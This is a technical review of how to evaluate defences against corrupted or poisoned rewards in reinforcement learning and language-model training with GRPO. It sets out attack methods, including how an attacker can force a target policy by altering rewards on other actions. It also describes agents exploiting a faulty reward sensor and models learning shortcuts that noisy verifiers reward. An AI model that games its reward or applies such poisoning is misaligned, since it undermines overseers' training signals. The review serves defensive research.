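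The clean run with the defence on should use the same setting as the run under attack, because a defender can't know in advance whether anyone will attack.

Using the same seeds for both agents makes differences easier to detect, because some of the random variation affects both and cancels out. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls from 13% to 9%. Researchers who make many comparisons also need a stricter threshold for significance. Among 48 comparisons of equally good methods, about two will look significant at the 5% level by chance.

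Finally, the attacker should know the defence and its setting and adapt to both. Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker can succeed faster by tracking what the agent has learned. If the defender chooses its setting at random, as Exp3-DARP does, the attacker can know the probabilities but not the current choice. Each agent should face the strongest attack that the researchers can find against it within the same budget. Otherwise, an attack designed for the undefended agent may fail against the defended one only because nobody adapted it.

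## Why the gain over an undefended agent is often small

After careful testing removes gains from tuning or luck, the remaining gain is often modest. The corruption may have done little harm to the undefended agent. The correction may only rescale the reward, or the observed rewards may not hold enough information to recover the true ones. The correction may also hurt performance about as much as it helps. These explanations predict different results, so an experimenter can often tell which one applies.

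### Tasks that resist poisoning

A defence has little to recover if the attack fails against an undefended agent. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows when attacks fail in *linear* problems, where each state and action has a list of numerical features, and both the reward and the chances of reaching each next state depend linearly on those features. The attacker wants the agent to follow a target policy in almost every episode. The attack counts as successful only if the total amount of tampering grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

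To keep the cost that low, the attacker leaves the target policy's rewards alone and changes the rewards for other actions. A learner that approaches the best policy tries those actions less and less often, so the attacker has less and less to pay for. The attack is possible if some set of altered reward weights meets three conditions:

- In every state the target policy visits, its action has a higher Q-value than any other action.
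- The target policy's own actions keep their true rewards.
- The weights stay within a fixed size.

Standard software can find the largest lead that the target's actions could have under the last two conditions. If that lead is positive, the attacker can impose the policy with little tampering. Otherwise, the tampering required grows in proportion to the number of episodes, even against a standard algorithm with no defence.

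Suppose there is one state, and actions A, B and C have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). With true weights of 0.8 and 0.4, the rewards are 0.8 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.48 for C. An attacker can make B look best by altering the rewards as if the first weight were 0, which lowers A's reward to 0 and C's to 0.16 but leaves B's at 0.4. An attacker who wants the agent to choose C has to keep C's reward at 0.48, so the two weights must add up to 1.2. At least one of A and B then has a reward of 0.6 or more, so C cannot look best.

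The researchers learned linear representations of three control tasks (HalfCheetah, MountainCar and Pendulum), applied the test to them and then attacked the agent. The agent adopted the attacker's policy in 97% to 100% of the cases the test labelled vulnerable, and resisted in 88% to 93% of those it labelled robust. The labels apply to the learned representation, not the task. Because the learning is partly random, the same task can be vulnerable in one run and robust in another.

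"Robust" also has a narrow meaning here. The result does not rule out an attack that corrupts a fixed share of rewards throughout training, because the attacker's budget then grows in proportion to the number of episodes, and it does not cover attackers who only want to lower the agent's score. Action evasion on Hopper, which ruined the agent by corrupting 1% of steps, is an attack of both kinds. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested attacks but no defences, so their results show where a defence can add little, but not how much it would help elsewhere.

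### Noise that mainly slows learning

Random errors may do little lasting harm even when they are common. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse GRPO training with a verifier that makes random mistakes. Let b be the probability that the model answers a question wrongly. In a simplified version of their analysis, b changes at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × b²(1 − b)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Only J can be negative, so its sign sets the direction. Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is zero, there is no systematic change. When a question has several kinds of right and wrong answer, the speed also depends on how the model spreads its answers among them, but the direction still depends only on J.

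The rate is also zero when b is 1. A model that never answers a question correctly learns nothing from it, even with clean rewards, so no correction can help there.

Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as long when J is 0.5. Their formula gives this result when the model is right half the time and p = q = 0.25. But once the model gets only 1% of answers wrong, learning runs at about a ninth of the clean speed, because verifier errors keep σ large when it would otherwise shrink. The last few points of accuracy can therefore take much longer than the estimate suggests.

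They tested the analysis by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems on the first attempt. The table shows its accuracy after 1,410 updates, averaged over five runs.

| J | p | q | Accuracy (%) | Share of the clean gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6 | 0.73 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0 | 0.40 |
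| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4 | 0.08 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | – |

The sign of J did set the direction, but the collapse at J = −0.1 was more severe than such a small value would suggest. Rad and colleagues suspect that overlong answers, which automatically received a reward of 0, lowered the effective J further.

The runs with positive J still finished 2 to 6 points below the clean run, so a correction had room to help within this training budget. It is unknown whether longer training would close the gap, but it probably wouldn't if training included a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which these runs didn't have. With that penalty, the model settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance, and a smaller J weakens the effect of the reward.

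At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The paper says that this agrees with its predictions for late training, but those predictions imply that false negatives should do more harm, because the error shrinks as 1/t² without them and only as 1/t with them, where t is training time. Early training explains the result better. If a model is rarely right and the verifier makes only false negatives, almost every reward is 0, so a rare accepted answer gets a large advantage.

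### How much noise language models tolerate

Some models lose surprisingly little accuracy when their rewards are tampered with. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and others (2025) that flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes J only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when no rewards were flipped, so a perfect defence could have added only 3.8 points. When 50% were flipped, which makes J zero, the model learned nothing.

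Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the questions had flipped rewards. J was 0.4, which should only have slowed learning, so J alone doesn't determine how much reward flipping a model can tolerate.

The Qwen result may also overstate how well models learn from bad rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama-3.1-8B could reconstruct only 3.8%. This suggests that many of the problems were in the Qwen model's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained the same Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Its performance improved steadily with correct rewards, improved little or not reliably with random or incorrect ones, and collapsed with inverted ones.

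The pattern of errors matters too. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems, where the reward is the share of unit tests that a program passes. In one version, they inverted the results for a whole group of answers at once. When they did this 20% of the time, the average reward stayed within 1 point of the clean score of 89.0 on a 100-point scale. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 better. At 30%, the reward was about 2 points below the clean score, and from 40% it was much lower.

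Errors in the results for individual answers did more harm than errors affecting whole groups. Inverting the results for individual answers 10% of the time led to a final score of 86.3. Inverting whole groups equally often led to 88.3, compared with 88.4 for clean training. Only two runs tested errors for individual answers, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

GRPO's normalisation helps explain why the gain is often small. Inverting all the rewards in a group exactly reverses every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the clean one, so it keeps its sign while p is below one half. A group in which every answer passes all the tests produces no update, even if the whole group is inverted. But if each answer's reward is inverted independently with 10% probability, at least one answer will look wrong in 57% of groups of eight perfect answers,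 and the model will receive a meaningless correction.

Language models used as judges can do more damage than either kind of random error. When a model with 4 billion parameters predicted the test results, the best score during training was 70.4, compared with 90.0 for clean training. With a 30-billion-parameter judge it was 87.1, though each judge had only one run. Plesner and colleagues tested no corrections, so these figures show only how much room a defence had to improve the score.

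When tampered rewards do little damage, an undefended agent scores about as well as one trained on clean rewards, and agents with different defences finish with similar scores. If noise only slows learning, the undefended agent falls behind at first but later catches up, so stopping the experiment early makes the defence look more valuable than it is.

### Corrections that only rescale the reward

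A mathematically valid reward correction can still change almost nothing. With two reward levels and a positive J, a surrogate reward often acts only as a larger learning rate. Even that may have no effect with Adam, a widely used method for updating neural networks, because Adam divides each update by the typical size of recent ones, which largely cancels any constant factor in the reward.

Two checks can identify this case. The first is to train the undefended agent again with its learning rate divided by J and, for a language model, the penalty for drifting from the reference model multiplied by J. If it then matches the defended agent, the correction only had the effect of changing these settings. The second is to compare the original learning curves. If the defended agent is only learning 1/J times as fast, its curve should look like the undefended curve compressed along the time axis,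 and both should reach the same final score.

If a gain remains after retuning, it has another cause. For example, the defense may have removed an incentive to prolong episodes or, when there are more than two reward levels, corrected the ranking of actions.

In practice, larger rewards don't act exactly like a larger learning rate, because PPO and GRPO clip large updates, and larger rewards cause updates to be clipped sooner. Rad and colleagues show that clipping barely matters when each update is small, but Plesner and colleagues show that it can invalidate simple arguments about scaling.

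Clipping can also raise scores about as much as the correction does. The main experiments in *Noise-corrected GRPO* left out clipping. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring it in a short test raised the uncorrected score by about 6 points, while the correction's largest gain with a real reward model was 6.7 points. Some of the correction's gain may therefore have come from making up for problems caused by the training setup.

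### Two worlds with the same rewards

In other cases the tampering does damage, but the learner cannot detect it. In the earlier example, the two actions succeed 80% and 75% of the time. If an attacker turns one in ten of the first action's rewards into zeros, the learner observes success rates of 72% and 75%. It would observe the same rates if the first action truly succeeded 72% of the time and nobody had interfered.

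| | World with an attack | World without an attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First action, observed average | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| First action, true average | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Second action, observed and true average | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Loss from choosing the first action | 0 | 0.03 |
| Loss from choosing the second action | 0.05 | 0 |

More data won't help, because each sequence of zeros and ones has the same probability in both worlds. An undefended agent picks the second action in either case. A defence that assumes an attack picks the first, which recovers the whole loss if there is an attack but loses 0.03 per choice if there isn't. It is worth using only if the chance of an attack exceeds 37.5%. A defender who doesn't know the odds can limit the worst case by picking the first action 62.5% of the time, for an average loss of about 0.019 in either world.

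Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) turned this kind of argument into a general theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their model, true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the observed reward can depend in any way on the true reward and the agent's state. Every possible world has a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't distinguish the two worlds, so it behaves identically in both. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds always add up to t.

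Suppose that over 100 steps the best policy earns 90 and the worst earns 10. In the mirror world, the worst policy becomes the best and earns 90. A policy that earns 90 in the first world earns 10 in the mirror world, 80 less than it could have. A policy that earns 50 in both falls short by 40 each time, and no policy can guarantee a smaller shortfall. More generally, the theorem shows that without assumptions about the corruption, every policy's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

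### Assumptions that help, and some that don't

Everitt and colleagues then limit the corruption by assuming that certain states are known to be safe and that at most k of the others give false rewards. They also make the task easy by assuming that the agent can reach any state, can stay in any state, and has many good states to choose from.

Even under these assumptions, an agent that treats the observed reward as evidence and reasons about what the true reward might be can still fail. After exploring, it settles in the state that seems best. But it could have made the same observations in a world where that state is the worst and the state that looked worst is the best, which requires only two false rewards. With 100 states that might be corrupt, the agent can lose 0.99 per step out of a possible 1. Better reasoning can't prevent this, because the agent has no evidence about which rewards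 are false.

An agent can limit the loss by optimising less hard. A *quantilising* agent picks at random among all the states whose observed reward is at least δ, instead of going to the state with the highest observed reward. If good states far outnumber corrupt ones, it will probably pick a good one. When at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the average loss under the assumptions above is at most about 0.06 per step.

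The experiment used a small grid with one corrupt tile, which appeared to give a reward of 1 but was truly worth 0, and one to four goal tiles worth 0.9. With four goals, ordinary Q-learning stayed at the corrupt tile and earned a true average of 0.009, while the quantilising agent earned 0.765 with δ = 0.8. No agent could earn more than 0.9, so the recovered share was at least 0.85. With one goal, the quantilising agent earned 0.378 with δ = 0.2 but only 0.049 with δ = 0.8, so a poor setting removed most of the benefit. Results varied greatly between runs because an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays there.

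### A second source of information

An ordinary agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no other evidence to check a false reward against. Everitt and colleagues show that this problem can disappear if the agent can also learn about a state while it is in other states. For example, a cleaning robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading. If it can ask someone in the kitchen whether showering is useful, it no longer has to rely on the faulty reading alone.

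The agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe place or from more than 2k places, at most k of which distort what it sees. With k = 1, three places are enough, because at least two are reliable and therefore agree.

This result assumes that the distortion depends on which state the agent is in, not on which state it is asking about. If a supervisor misjudges showering no matter where the agent asks from, asking from more states only repeats the mistake. The source of the information also matters, because watching a person act tells the agent mainly about states close to the current one, which may all be affected, while a careful evaluation in a laboratory can cover any state.

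In the two-action example, a few trusted checks would be enough to detect the attack. The attack produces 8 false zeros for every 20 genuine ones, so 29% of the first action's zeros are false. Rechecking ten of that action's zeros would expose at least one false zero about 97% of the time, whereas without an attack it would expose none.

Without such checks, adding data does not change the gain, and defences with opposite assumptions each perform best when their own assumptions hold. In that case, a small trusted sample helps far more than a lot more training. In Zhu and Kang's tests with wrong answer keys, the forward correction failed even when given the true error rates, because those rates did not identify which keys were wrong.

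### When the correction costs too much

The remaining possibility is that the learner has the information it needs, but extracting it does enough harm to offset the benefit. Surrogate rewards become noisier as J approaches zero, and filters discard true rewards along with false ones.

This trade-off depends on the amount of data. For example, when rewards follow a bell curve, a median needs about 57% more of them than an average to be equally precise. Suppose that an action's true rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3, and an attacker raises 1% of them by 1. In the long run, the average is wrong by 0.01 and the median by only about 0.004. But with fewer than about 500 rewards, random error matters more than the attack, and the poisoned average is typically closer to the true mean than the median is.

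Whether a defence is worth using also depends on how likely an attack is. In Sasnauskas and colleagues' grid, the robust transformer gained 124 per episode under attack and lost 40 without one. If these are the only two possibilities, it is the better choice only when the chance of an attack exceeds about 24%. A defence can undo most of the damage in a test and still be a bad choice for a system that is rarely attacked.

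When rewards have not been tampered with, an agent that corrects them scores lower than an undefended one or needs more data to reach the same score. Under attack, it may score lower at first and overtake the undefended agent later. Its final scores may also differ more between runs, because individual corrected rewards vary more.

### When gains are large

A defence can produce a large gain only if the undefended agent fails badly, which usually means that the corruption has changed which behaviour looks best. The defender also needs reliable information about how the rewards were corrupted, and enough data to use it. The CartPole test with 70% noise and known error rates met all of these conditions, as did the MCVL tests, where the agents first learned from clean data.

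For language models, it is fairly well established that the gains are small when the errors are random, though mainly for Qwen models on mathematics and code. With real verifiers, corrections have typically added between 1 and 7 points. There is no reliable average, and Gupta and Joshi compare only the direction of effects across studies, because the models, budgets and standards differ too much to compare their size. When models can learn to exploit an error, the damage is often much greater, and so is the possible gain. For example, discounting answers that resembled a shortcut recovered about two thirds to three quarters of the lost performance.

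The evidence that gains are often small is weaker for games and control tasks. Small gains are common under mild random noise, as on HalfCheetah with 10% of rewards corrupted. But with 50% corrupted, the distributional critic recovered 80% of the loss, although that kind of corruption suited its method. Many other studies don't include a score for an agent trained on clean rewards, so we can't tell what share of the loss their defences recovered. Few of them tested an attacker who adapted to the defence, so the usual gain against such an attacker is also unknown.
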